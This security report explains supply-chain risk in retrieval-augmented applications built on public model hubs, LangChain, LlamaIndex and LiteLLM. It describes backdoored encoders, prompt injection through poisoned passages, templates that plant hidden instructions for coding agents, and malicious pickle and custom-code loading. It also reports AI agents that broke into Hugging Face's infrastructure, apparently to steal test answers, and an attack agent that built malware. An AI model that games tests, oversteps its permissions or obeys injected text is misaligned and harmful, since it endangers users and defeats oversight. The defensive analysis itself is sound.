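# Supply-chain risk in public model hubs and RAG frameworks

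## How a retrieval application is assembled from public components

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application answers a question by fetching relevant documents and giving them to a language model along with the question. This lets a company use a model with its own current documents, even though the model wasn't trained on them. Few companies build such a system from scratch. They usually download an encoder, a model that turns text into vectors so that a computer can compare texts by meaning, from a model hub. A hub is a public site where anyone can download models that others have uploaded, and Hugging Face is the best known. The code that connects the parts tends to come from an orchestration library such as LangChain or LlamaIndex, which developers install from a package registry, a public site that distributes code, such as PyPI for Python.

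Supply-chain risk is the chance that one of these borrowed parts causes harm, often to people who have never heard of it. Someone may have tampered with the part, or it may contain an accidental flaw that an attacker can exploit.

### One question, from customer to answer

A developer at an online shop, for example, might use Python and LangChain to build an assistant that answers customers' questions. For the encoder she picks all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model on Hugging Face that turns a short text into a vector of 384 numbers. She could train her own, but *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the cost of training as the reason reuse of public encoders is so common. She keeps the vectors in an open-source vector store, a database that searches by similarity. A hosted generator, which is a large language model running on a provider's servers and billed by use, writes the answers.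 The assistant connects to that provider through LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that offers one interface to many providers' models and so holds the shop's access keys.

The corpus, the collection of documents that the assistant searches, consists of the shop's help pages, its terms of sale and some product manuals. Before any customer uses the assistant, the developer's code splits these documents into passages of a paragraph or two. The encoder turns each passage into a vector, and the vector store saves these vectors, which form the index, alongside the text.

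Now a customer asks whether she can send back headphones after opening the box. The encoder turns her question into a vector as well, and the assistant compares it with every vector in the index. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, the score of a document d for an input x is

s(x, d) = sim(f(x), g(d))

where f is the encoder for questions, g the encoder for documents, and sim a measure of how alike two vectors are. Usually sim is the inner product (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results) or cosine similarity, which divides that sum by the lengths of both vectors so that only their direction counts. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, one network does the work of both f and g. The retriever, which is the encoder together with the search, then returns the K documents with the highest scores:

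R(x; D, K) = the top K documents d in the corpus D, ranked by s(x, d)

Suppose K is 3. The page on returning opened goods scores 0.71, the general thirty-day rule 0.66, an exception for in-ear headphones 0.58, and the warranty terms 0.55. The retriever passes on the first three and drops the warranty terms. If the exception had scored 0.54, the warranty terms would have taken its place, and the assistant might well have promised a refund that the shop would refuse. Whoever controls f and g can therefore control which of the shop's true statements reach the customer without changing the corpus.

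*HIJACKRAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure for the last step, in which the application puts the retrieved passages and the question into a prompt template, a fixed text with an instruction to answer from the supplied context. In the shop's case, LangChain fills in the template and LiteLLM passes the result to the generator, which writes the answer. The generator does not receive the scores, and it has no dependable way to tell the shop's instructions from a sentence in a retrieved passage, since both reach it as text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows text in its input as if its operator had written it.

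Some assistants use agentic search, in which the language model decides whether it has enough evidence and, if not, writes another query. The input x then contains both the customer's question and the model's query. Xu and colleagues point out that a bad passage in the first round can steer both the second query and the decision to stop searching.

### What arrives on the shop's server

LangChain advertises on its PyPI page that a developer can connect to the big model providers in under ten lines of code. But those lines rely on packages that require other packages, which the installer also fetches. A package installed because another package requires it, rather than because the developer chose it, is a transitive dependency.

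The core of LlamaIndex had 29 dependencies in April 2026, according to DepScope's *llama-index-core*, an entry on a third-party site that tracks packages. The listed dependencies include software for web requests, databases, images and numerical work, and some have dependencies of their own. LlamaIndex's *llama-index 0.14.19* describes the llama-index package as the core plus a selection of integrations, so a developer who installs it instead of llama-index-core gets more code. LangChain keeps many of its integrations in separate optional packages, including the one for Hugging Face models.

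Later, when the assistant first starts, Hugging Face's library looks up the encoder by name and downloads the files in its repository: the checkpoint, which contains the saved weights; configuration files, which describe the network's shape; and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the encoder reads. Some encoders also need their own Python code from the same repository, but the shop's encoder does not.

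| What arrives | Who published it | What normally gets checked |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, LiteLLM, the vector store | Each project's maintainers, through PyPI | That the file matches the one PyPI holds |
| Transitive dependencies | Dozens of other projects, most of them unknown to the developer | The same |
| Encoder weights | The account that owns the hub repository | Automated scans for dangerous files, but not how the model behaves |
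| Configuration and tokenizer | The same account | The same scans |
| Custom model code, if any | The same account | Whatever the developer reads before she allows it to run |
| Generator | The provider, which keeps the weights | Nothing on the shop's side, which receives only answers |

Checking a downloaded file against the registry protects against damage or substitution in transit, but it does not show what the file does. PyPI does not review code before publication, and the volume alone would make review hard. PyPI (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files and more than 130,000 new projects that year.

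The publisher's identity also gives less assurance than it seems to. One PyPI account, in the name of LlamaIndex founder Jerry Liu, lists 795 projects, including llama-index, its core and many integrations. That is legitimate, but an attacker who took over the account could probably publish under many trusted names at once. DepScope lists an API token as the method used to upload llama-index-core to PyPI in April 2026. Such a token is a secret string that lets a script upload releases, so anyone who steals it can upload them too.

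### Names and versions

The developer's code identifies the encoder by an account name followed by a model name. A hub repository has a history of revisions, and unless the code requests a particular one, the name resolves to the newest revision on the main branch, which is normally the owner's latest upload. The library keeps a copy on the shop's server, but when the assistant restarts with a connection to the hub, the library by default checks for newer files and downloads them. The shop could therefore end up running a different encoder from the one it tested, without changing its own code.

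Package registries work in a similar way. If the developer requests LiteLLM without specifying a version, the installer takes the newest release that is compatible with everything else. Pinning a component to one exact version prevents this, but many projects seem not to do it. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's analysis of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM when attackers released two malicious versions of it in March 2026. Of these packages, 88% had no version limit that would have kept the malicious versions out. The shop chose LiteLLM directly, but developers who installed one of those packages could have pinned LiteLLM themselves only if they knew it was there.

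### How many applications share the same parts

Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. According to theCUBE Research, the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026. Hugging Face's undated *Hub documentation* now gives a figure of over 3 million.

Almost all use falls on a sliver of these. By the count in theCUBE Research, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. The favourites are mostly small and old. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a second-hand summary of the hub's own mid-year figures, puts the shop's encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, at 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or some 220 million a month. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026. (The counter on a model's own page covers only the previous 30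 days, as Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, notes, so it gives a much smaller number.)

LangChain is downloaded far more often than LlamaIndex. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to llama-index*, which takes both figures from the same counter, shows 174.2 million downloads a month for LangChain and 5.5 million for LlamaIndex's core, a ratio of roughly thirty to one. That page is undated, but the LlamaIndex release it lists is older than the one current in early April 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported more than 52 million LangChain downloads in one week of March 2026, and pepy.tech's *langchain* showed 159.0 million over 30 days in early November 2026, or about 37 million a week. DepScope put LlamaIndex's core at 1.49 million downloads a week in early April 2026.

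None of these figures counts applications or people. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls such counts highly inaccurate because local caches lower them, private mirrors can raise or lower them, and some scripts exist only to inflate them. Hugging Face adds that automated systems inflate the numbers, particularly for small models. Something besides ordinary installation must also have affected the March figures for LangChain. Current versions of LangChain cannot run without a companion package, langchain-core, which should therefore have at least as many downloads. Yet The Hacker News listed only 23 million for langchain-core, less than half of LangChain's count. By November 2026, the two monthly counts on pepy.tech were nearly equal, at about 158 and 159 million.

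Automated downloads still matter when assessing supply-chain risk. A build server that reinstalls every package whenever a programmer changes the code will also install a malicious release, and it often has access to passwords and keys. Although download counts are a poor measure of how many businesses use LangChain, they are a somewhat better measure of how many chances a malicious release would have to run.

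### Three problems that look alike from outside

If the assistant gives the customer a false answer about her headphones, or a stranger obtains the shop's access keys, the cause may be a tampered component, one that somebody has deliberately altered or faked. The possible damage depends on whether the tampering is in code or in weights. Malicious code in LiteLLM, or in a transitive dependency, runs with the assistant's own permissions and can read the keys and the customers' messages. Malicious weights can only change what the encoder computes, although some file formats for weights can also carry code. An encoder with a backdoor ranks passages normally until a certain word or topic appears in the question, and then ranks the wrong ones first. In the case that Xu and colleagues study, the victim has only downloaded the wrong checkpoint, and the corpus, the prompts and the language model are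 all sound.

The cause may also be a vulnerability, an unintended flaw in a component. *LangDrained*, an account by the security company Cyera, describes three such flaws in LangChain and its sister library LangGraph. One let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, another lay in deserialisation (rebuilding program objects from stored data), and the third let an attacker insert commands into a database query. To exploit these flaws, an attacker still had to find a way to feed input to a running application, whereas a tampered package can do damage as soon as it runs.

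Installing every new release immediately brings in security fixes quickly, but it can bring in malicious uploads just as fast. Never updating avoids new malicious releases but leaves old vulnerabilities unfixed. Many systems appear to be running outdated versions. LangChain 1.4.8 was current in early November 2026, yet pepy.tech lists the much older 0.1.11 as the third most downloaded version of the preceding quarter, with 9.9 million downloads.

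A poisoned document in the corpus can cause a false answer even when every component works correctly. Zhang and colleagues show how an attacker can do this by adding texts to the collection, without being able to read the corpus or query the generator. Each text resembles an expected question closely enough to rank among the top K, and contains an instruction that diverts the generator from the question to the attacker's answer. Xu and colleagues object that such an attacker often cannot add texts, because many organisations search a collection that outsiders cannot edit. This objection applies to the shop as long as its staff write the help pages, but not once the assistant also searches customer reviews or product descriptions from outside sellers.

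A poisoned document becomes a supply-chain problem when a tampered encoder retrieves it; without one, no third-party component is at fault. Several of the earlier backdoors that Xu and colleagues list work this way, steering the search towards a passage the attacker has planted. Their own attack needs no planted passage because it makes the encoder return a document already in the victim's collection.

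## How a malicious model repository gets downloaded

A tampered encoder can do harm only after a developer or a script downloads it. Some attackers publish a new repository and persuade developers to choose it, which works only if a developer makes a mistake, though often an understandable one. Others take over a repository name that existing code already requests. A developer who chose a safe repository years ago may then receive the attacker's files the next time her application checks for an update.

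### Look-alike names and copied pages

Hugging Face account names are unique, but anyone can upload a model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to their own account. Only the account name, before the slash in a model's address, identifies the publisher, and a developer searching for a model by name may hardly look at the account name.

Attackers register account names that seem to belong to someone else, which is known as typosquatting. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes fake organisations on Hugging Face whose names resemble or exactly match those of known companies. An exact match is possible if the real company hasn't registered its name on the site.

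The rest of the disguise is easy to fake. An attacker can copy the genuine model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model, in a minute because it is a text file in the repository. The attacker can also run a script that downloads the repository repeatedly to raise its download count, and use fake accounts to like it. If the numbers rise fast enough, the repository may reach the hub's list of trending models, where it also attracts people who were not looking for it.

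### The privacy-filter copy of May 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which The Hacker News describes as a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The shop's developer might well want such a model to strip names and addresses from customers' messages before she adds them to the index. OpenAI published it as openai/privacy-filter, and soon afterwards someone published a copy as Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

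*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes what happened to people who chose the copy. HiddenLayer found the malicious code on 7 May. The attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF about the model. Their one important change was an instruction to download the whole repository and run a script from it (start.bat on Windows, loader.py on Linux or macOS). Genuine model cards often contain commands to run, so this would not have looked odd. The attackers did not need to hide code in a weights file, a method the next section explains, because the victims started the program themselves.

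The script first set up a dummy model and printed fake training output, so that it looked like ordinary machine-learning work to anyone watching the screen. It then called a function that fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The function's name suggested that it checked whether the files were intact. Because the command was stored on another site, the attackers could replace it at any time without changing the repository. A scan of the repository could have found the code that fetched the command, but not the command itself.

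On Linux and macOS the command failed without showing an error. On Windows it started a chain of downloads that ended with an infostealer, a program that collects secrets and sends them to the attacker. This one collected saved browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, login details for remote servers, and screenshots. A developer at the shop who tested the model on her Windows laptop could therefore have lost her credentials there, even if the shop's server ran Linux. HiddenLayer advises victims to wipe the machine instead of trying to clean it, and to replace every credential stored on it. Stolen session cookies can let a thief into an account without the password or the second login step.

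The repository reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fit neither pattern. This is strong evidence that the likes were fake, but only indirect evidence about the downloads. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads and no estimate of how many people ran the script, so the number of victims could be a tiny fraction of 244,000.

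Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. By then the attackers had probably been active for two weeks. HiddenLayer found six more repositories under an account called anthfu, all uploaded on 24 April. Each contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. Their names imitated those of well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. In October 2026, the security company Pluto Security reported fake repositories that imitated Qwen2, an older model in Alibaba's Qwen family.

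### Old names with new owners

Checking the account name does not help if the account has changed hands. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, a study from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face user or organisation account. The new owner could then create a repository with the old model name, and code that requested the old address would download the new files.

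Suppose the shop expands to Portugal, and the developer picks a Portuguese encoder from a small start-up. If the start-up later closes and deletes its account, the assistant's requests to the hub fail, which gives the developer a reason to investigate. But if a larger company buys the start-up and moves the encoder to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. Nothing breaks, so the developer has no reason to change her code. If the buyer then deletes the start-up's empty account, the redirect continues to work until an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model at the old address. The hub then serves the new upload instead of redirecting, so the shop's assistant switches from the genuine encoder to the attacker's without any failed requests.

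Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI offers many Hugging Face models in its own catalogue, and some that Google had marked as verified came from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model with code that would connect to their own server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the isolated container it ran in, which had limited reach. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the endpoint running the model, which gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment. They removed their code after each test. Since they reported the problem to Google in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist and blocked their deployment.

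Saraf and Balassiano also searched GitHub and found thousands of projects, some of them popular, that referred to models whose account names anyone could register. The model names appeared in default settings and example notebooks as well as in the main code, so a user could depend on an abandoned account without having typed its name. These findings measure exposure. The takeovers they describe are their own demonstrations, and the study does not show how often criminals use the method.

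Pinning the encoder to one revision would protect the shop here. An attacker's new repository would not contain that revision, so the download would fail, which is much easier to notice than a changed encoder.

### Stolen accounts and the hub itself

An attacker who has stolen a publisher's password or access token does not need to imitate a trusted repository, because the real one already has a genuine name, model card and download count. If the stolen credentials allow writing to the repository, the attacker can upload a new revision, which will reach every application that has not pinned the model to a specific revision. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* covers an earlier intrusion that affected secrets stored in Spaces, the applications that users host on the hub. Hugging Face responded by abolishing organisation-wide tokens and improving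 its detection of leaked tokens, which it then invalidates. It also planned to replace its older read and write tokens with ones with narrower permissions.

An attacker can sometimes replace a model without stealing the publisher's credentials. Hugging Face has a bot that converts models to Safetensors, a format meant to hold weights without executable code, and proposes the converted files to the models' owners. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, HiddenLayer built a malicious model that let it impersonate this bot. An attacker could have done the same to send changes to any repository whose owners trusted the bot, and so replace their models.

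The largest possible target is the hub's own infrastructure, where an intruder who could alter stored files might change many publishers' models at once. In July 2026 an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the hub's data processing to run code on one of its machines. The intruder took control of that machine, collected credentials for cloud services and computing clusters, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used.

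Hugging Face reported finding no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also checked its published packages and container images, the ready-made software bundles that servers run, and found them clean. The company closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens.

The intruder was a group of AI agents. OpenAI announced on 21 July that they were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes from the technical timeline that Hugging Face later published. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and lists five customer datasets that the agents reached.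 Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test they were taking. If so, they had little reason to alter an encoder, but a criminal with the same access might have had a reason to do so.

Hugging Face's finding of no evidence of tampering also doesn't prove that none occurred, because it depends on the logs and machines the company was able to examine. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the agents obtained some write permissions and reached source code repositories, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised change there. A developer who had recorded her encoder's hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, before 9 July could check for herself whether the file had changed. Otherwise, she would have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

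### How common malicious repositories are

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the security project Malspark's scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious repositories, about one in 655,000, with 2,428 downloads between them.

All five contained language models in GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own computer. A GGUF file can include a chat template, which determines how the software arranges a conversation before passing it to the model. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* warns that most users have little idea what their models receive this way.

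Two of the repositories came from an account called Mir2k, whose owner had attached a Windows trojan that gives an outsider remote control to the end of the model file. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026), a change to the chat template on 26 November made the model start every reply with a command that would unpack and run the trojan. The templates in the other three repositories contained hidden instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found all five disabled by 29 November, though a copy of one file was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models.

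Düzgün's title counts every download as a victim, which almost certainly overstates the number of victims. By ThreatRoundup's figures, the Mir2k repositories account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and anyone who downloaded them before 26 November received the trojan without the command that starts it. After that date, a person or an agent still had to run the command. Some of the downloads may also have come from automated systems.

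The rate of one in 655,000 is probably too low. Düzgün's analysis concentrates on chat templates and data after the weights, which are two parts of a GGUF file. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), the scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the rate among those is about one in 45,000. The result is much weaker evidence about the other three million repositories. Such a check can also miss malware in a GGUF repository. Five of the six anthfu repositories had GGUF in their names, but the malicious code was in a separate script.

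A scan on a single day also misses repositories the hub has already removed. If attackers published one malicious repository every day and Hugging Face removed each one after a day, a scan would find about one of the year's 365. The privacy-filter copy disappeared from the hub more than six months before Düzgün's scan. Its download counter had shown about a hundred times the total for Düzgün's five repositories, though most of those downloads may have been fake.

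Some attackers use the hub without putting malware in a model repository. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* covers a campaign that the security company JFrog uncovered, most of it from 29 and 30 November, just after the Malspark scan. The attackers created at least 3,501 Spaces and 201 model repositories, some of which held fake pages while others were empty. The Spaces led visitors through GitHub to an outside website that tricked them into installing an infostealer. Other attackers have used the hub as free storage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* reports that the security company Bitdefender found Android malware in the hub's datasets, with a new variant about every 15 minutes. The campaign seems to have infected thousands of people, none of whom needed to download a model. We can learn little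 from either campaign about the danger to the shop's assistant, but both show how much the answer depends on what we count as a malicious repository.

Earlier counts mainly covered model files that run code when loaded. JFrog reported about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that many seemed to come from a South Korean research network, which suggests that security researchers had uploaded them as tests. JFrog's researchers responded to this kind of doubt in Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), saying that researchers' test files are usually harmless, whereas the ones they had found gave an outsider control of the user's computer. A careless researcher could still upload a dangerous file, so the count is better evidence of how many dangerous files JFrog could recognise than of how many attackers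 were active.

Scanners also miss some files of the kind they are built to find. Help Net Security describes two malicious models that the security company ReversingLabs discovered in early 2025, after they had apparently been on the hub for more than eight months. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged them. The uploader had compressed them in an unusual format and deliberately damaged the files so that the scanner stopped with an error, but the malicious code came before the damage and could still run. Hugging Face removed both models and improved the scanner, but a count of malicious models made before then would have left them out.

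These counts are hardly informative about backdoored weights. The Malspark scan could have returned the same five repositories whether the hub held no backdoored encoders that day or several hundred. The scanners look for code, suspicious text or misplaced data, and a backdoored encoder needs none of these. Its file can have the correct format and size and contain only numbers, some of which differ from those in the genuine model. An encoder like the one Xu and colleagues built could pass every check that Düzgün describes. To notice the backdoor, someone would have to run the encoder and compare its rankings on questions with and without a trigger that only the attacker knows.

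## Code that runs when a model is loaded

If an encoder file holds only numbers, an attacker can use it to distort the shop's search results but not to read the shop's access keys. Many model repositories hold more than numbers. A library such as Hugging Face's transformers loads a model by rebuilding a program object from saved files, and some of those files contain instructions for rebuilding it. If an attacker wrote the instructions, they run on the shop's server with the assistant's permissions, often before the encoder has processed any questions.

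Attackers mostly put malicious instructions in one of three places: a weights file in the pickle format, a Python file that accompanies the model, or a language model's chat template.

### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving program objects, and PyTorch, the framework behind most public encoders, has long used it for checkpoints. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a pickle file is a series of short instructions that Python carries out in order. These instructions can import a function from a library on the machine, call a function with arguments stored in the file, or alter existing objects. A normal checkpoint might import PyTorch's function for rebuilding a table of weights and call it with the table's size and contents. A malicious checkpoint is also a valid pickle file, but it can import the function that passes commands to the operating system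 and call it with the attacker's command.

The command often runs while the file is loading, but some files return an object that runs the attacker's code only when the application uses the model. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports 41 malicious models found on Hugging Face in the spring of 2026. Of these, 22 acted during loading and 19 only afterwards. A developer who checked the models only by loading them on a spare machine would have missed almost half of them.

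PyTorch now has a restricted loader that accepts only functions on a fixed list, but harmless models sometimes need functions that aren't on it. Ali and Case describe PickleBall, a research tool that works out a separate list for each model library. It blocked all 84 files in a collection of malicious models, but also 51 of 252 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues add that 36 of those 51 belonged to YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. A developer whose model won't load may turn the restriction off.

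Pickle is less common than it was, but many popular repositories still contain it. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month, so users who avoid little-known publishers can still encounter pickle files.

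### Custom Python and trust_remote_code

The transformers library contains code for hundreds of network designs, but a new encoder may use a design that it lacks. The publisher can then put Python files in the repository and add an auto_map entry to the configuration file to tell the library which class in which file to use. By default the library stops with an error when it finds this entry, and the developer has to set the trust_remote_code option to true to continue. The library then downloads the Python files and imports them, which runs their code. This happens before the library reads any weights, so the attack works whatever format the weights are in.

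The shop's all-MiniLM-L6-v2 needs no custom code, but several well-known retrieval encoders have needed it. The model cards for Nomic's nomic-embed-text-v1 and Alibaba's gte-large-en-v1.5 have both included instructions to set trust_remote_code to true. Developers can easily do this in LangChain, whose class for Hugging Face encoders passes loading options to the underlying library, and in LlamaIndex, whose equivalent class has a trust_remote_code parameter that is false by default. If the shop's developer copies a working example from a model card or tutorial, she probably copies this permission too, and neither LangChain nor LlamaIndex requires her to confirm it.

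The permission also covers whatever code the repository holds when the application downloads it, so the publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, can later change any version she may have read. Pinning the encoder to one revision helps, but is not always enough. The configuration of gte-large-en-v1.5, for example, has pointed to code in another of the publisher's repositories, and a developer has to pin that code separately.

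Custom code is common enough that refusing it would rule out many models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs, including Hugging Face. Most of their publishers presumably needed a network design that the standard library lacked, so a developer can infer little about a repository's safety from the presence of Python files alone.

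### Chat templates

The chat templates in GGUF files and other language-model repositories are short programs, usually written in Jinja. A template can contain conditions and loops, and it runs each time the software prepares a conversation, rather than once when the model is loaded.

A malicious template can do harm without running any command itself, by adding instructions that the user never sees, as the templates that Malspark found did. It can also try to break out of the template language and run Python on the machine. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), transformers runs templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks the escape attempts in the case the report covers, but servers that use plain Jinja lack this protection.

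Chat templates matter little for the shop's current setup, because its assistant sends prompts to a hosted generator and its encoder doesn't take conversations as input. They would matter if the shop ran a generator on its own server, perhaps to keep customers' messages in-house.

### The agent that published all three

The case in ThreatRoundup's article, which JFrog investigated, combined all three methods in one repository. On 24 November 2026, a new account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, apparently a version of Meta's small Llama model. Its configuration used auto_map to point to the attacker's Python files. Two pickle files contained the same malicious code, and the chat template contained code meant to escape from Jinja. The malicious code collected the settings and passwords available to the running program, along with any token that gave access to the computing cluster, and uploaded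 them to a Hugging Face repository the attacker controlled. A company that watches for connections to unfamiliar servers could easily miss the upload, because machines that load models often need to contact Hugging Face.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had produced it. The stolen data showed JFrog that the author was ARTEX, an AI agent built to attack computer systems and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent had published its own API key, database password and task list by testing its malware. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing it.

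Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model that had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning on it but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data from real victims in either place where the code deposited it. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can assemble and publish such a repository, but there is no evidence that the repository fooled anyone.

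Current defaults would have stopped every route to running code in the first model. The transformers library restricts what the template can do and refuses custom code unless the developer allows it, and PyTorch 2.6 and later refuse the pickle files. These defaults work only if a library applies them every time it loads code, and in 2026 researchers found several cases in which Hugging Face's own libraries did not.

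### The diffusers flaws

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has its own version of trust_remote_code. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 2026) describes a group of flaws that let a repository run its code without the user's permission. Zaban and Shani, who work for the security company Zafran, say the library is downloaded about seven million times a month.

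Diffusers loads a model in two stages. First, while downloading the repository, it reads the configuration and checks whether the model needs custom code. If the check passes, it then reads the downloaded files again, decides which code to use and imports it. In the vulnerable versions, only the first stage checked for permission to run custom code, so any repository that looked harmless in the first stage and contained code in the second could bypass this check. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

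The flaws have three entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard numbering of publicly known vulnerabilities:

- In CVE-2026-44827, the two stages used different rules to recognise custom code, so the loader could treat a file as code that the check had ignored.
- CVE-2026-45804 depended on timing. During the first stage the library requested the configuration, checked it, and then requested the rest of the repository separately. An attacker could change the repository between these two requests.
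- CVE-2026-44513 covers three variants in which the check looked at the wrong repository or never ran, because the model was already in a local folder and the library had nothing to download.

The first and third have a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and the second has 7.5. The timing attack was the hardest to carry out. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, so an attacker would have had to change a popular repository many times and hope that somebody was downloading it at that moment. With 10,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, the attacker would catch about one victim for every 29 changes. People who started downloading just after a change would see the normal request for permission, which might give the attacker away.

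The local-folder variants are more troubling because keeping a reviewed copy of a model on one's own server is sensible practice. A local copy still helped against changes on the hub, but in these versions diffusers skipped the check when loading it. A team that had copied a model without reading every file had less protection than it thought.

Like Zaban and Shani, OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to the developers having put the check in the download function instead of where the library loads the code. Version 0.38.0 moved it there. Zaban and Shani date that release to 30 April 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates it to 1 May. The Hacker News reported that the maintainers advised users who couldn't upgrade to load only repositories and local folders they had audited,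 and to check local copies for unexpected Python files before loading them.

### The transformers flaws

The shop doesn't generate images, so it doesn't need diffusers, but it loads its encoder through transformers, where researchers found a flaw with a similar effect. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes an attack that needs only one extra line in a model's configuration file. The library copied every entry in that file into its internal settings, including one that selects the code for the attention calculation. If that setting named another repository on the hub, the library would download a Python package from there and import it. The library never checked trust_remote_code, because the developers had built this feature to fetch faster attention code, not to load custom models.

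The flaw, CVE-2026-4372, could be exploited only if the user had installed an optional package called kernels. Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) reported the public disclosure on 10 June, three months after the fix.

Pluto Security lists versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x as vulnerable, while NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists all versions before 5.3.0. Pluto Security's range is probably more accurate, because the company traced the vulnerable code to the release that introduced it. Tools that rely on the NVD record will also flag versions before 4.56.0.

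Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions of transformers during the 27 weeks before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of kernels. Even if everyone who downloaded kernels also had a vulnerable version of transformers, they would account for less than 1% of the vulnerable downloads. Pluto Security replies that kernels is standard on machines with graphics processors, which often hold the most valuable credentials. That may be true of many such machines, but probably not all of them, given how few downloads kernels had. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions of transformers still accounted for about 23% of its weekly downloads.

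According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5241*, a second flaw affected version 5.2.0 when users loaded LightGlue, a model for matching points between images. Even if a user set trust_remote_code to false, the library used the value in the model's configuration file instead. Whoever published the model could therefore override the user's refusal to run remote code.

Zaban and Shani found a third problem, which affects users who do allow custom code. Transformers normally loads all of a repository's files from the revision it started with. In some cases it didn't specify that revision when it fetched the code, so a publisher could add malicious code in the short interval between the first request and the request for the code, then remove it afterwards. The library printed a warning about the newer file but still ran it. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem. Even developers who have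 carefully read and approved an encoder's code are at risk, since the code that runs may differ from the code they read.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Safetensors was designed to avoid pickle's risk of running code when a model is loaded. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each table of weights. The numbers follow the header. The format has no instructions for importing or calling functions, so the loader only has to copy the numbers into memory. The repository for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has both safetensors and pickle versions of its weights, and transformers loads the safetensors file by default when both are present.

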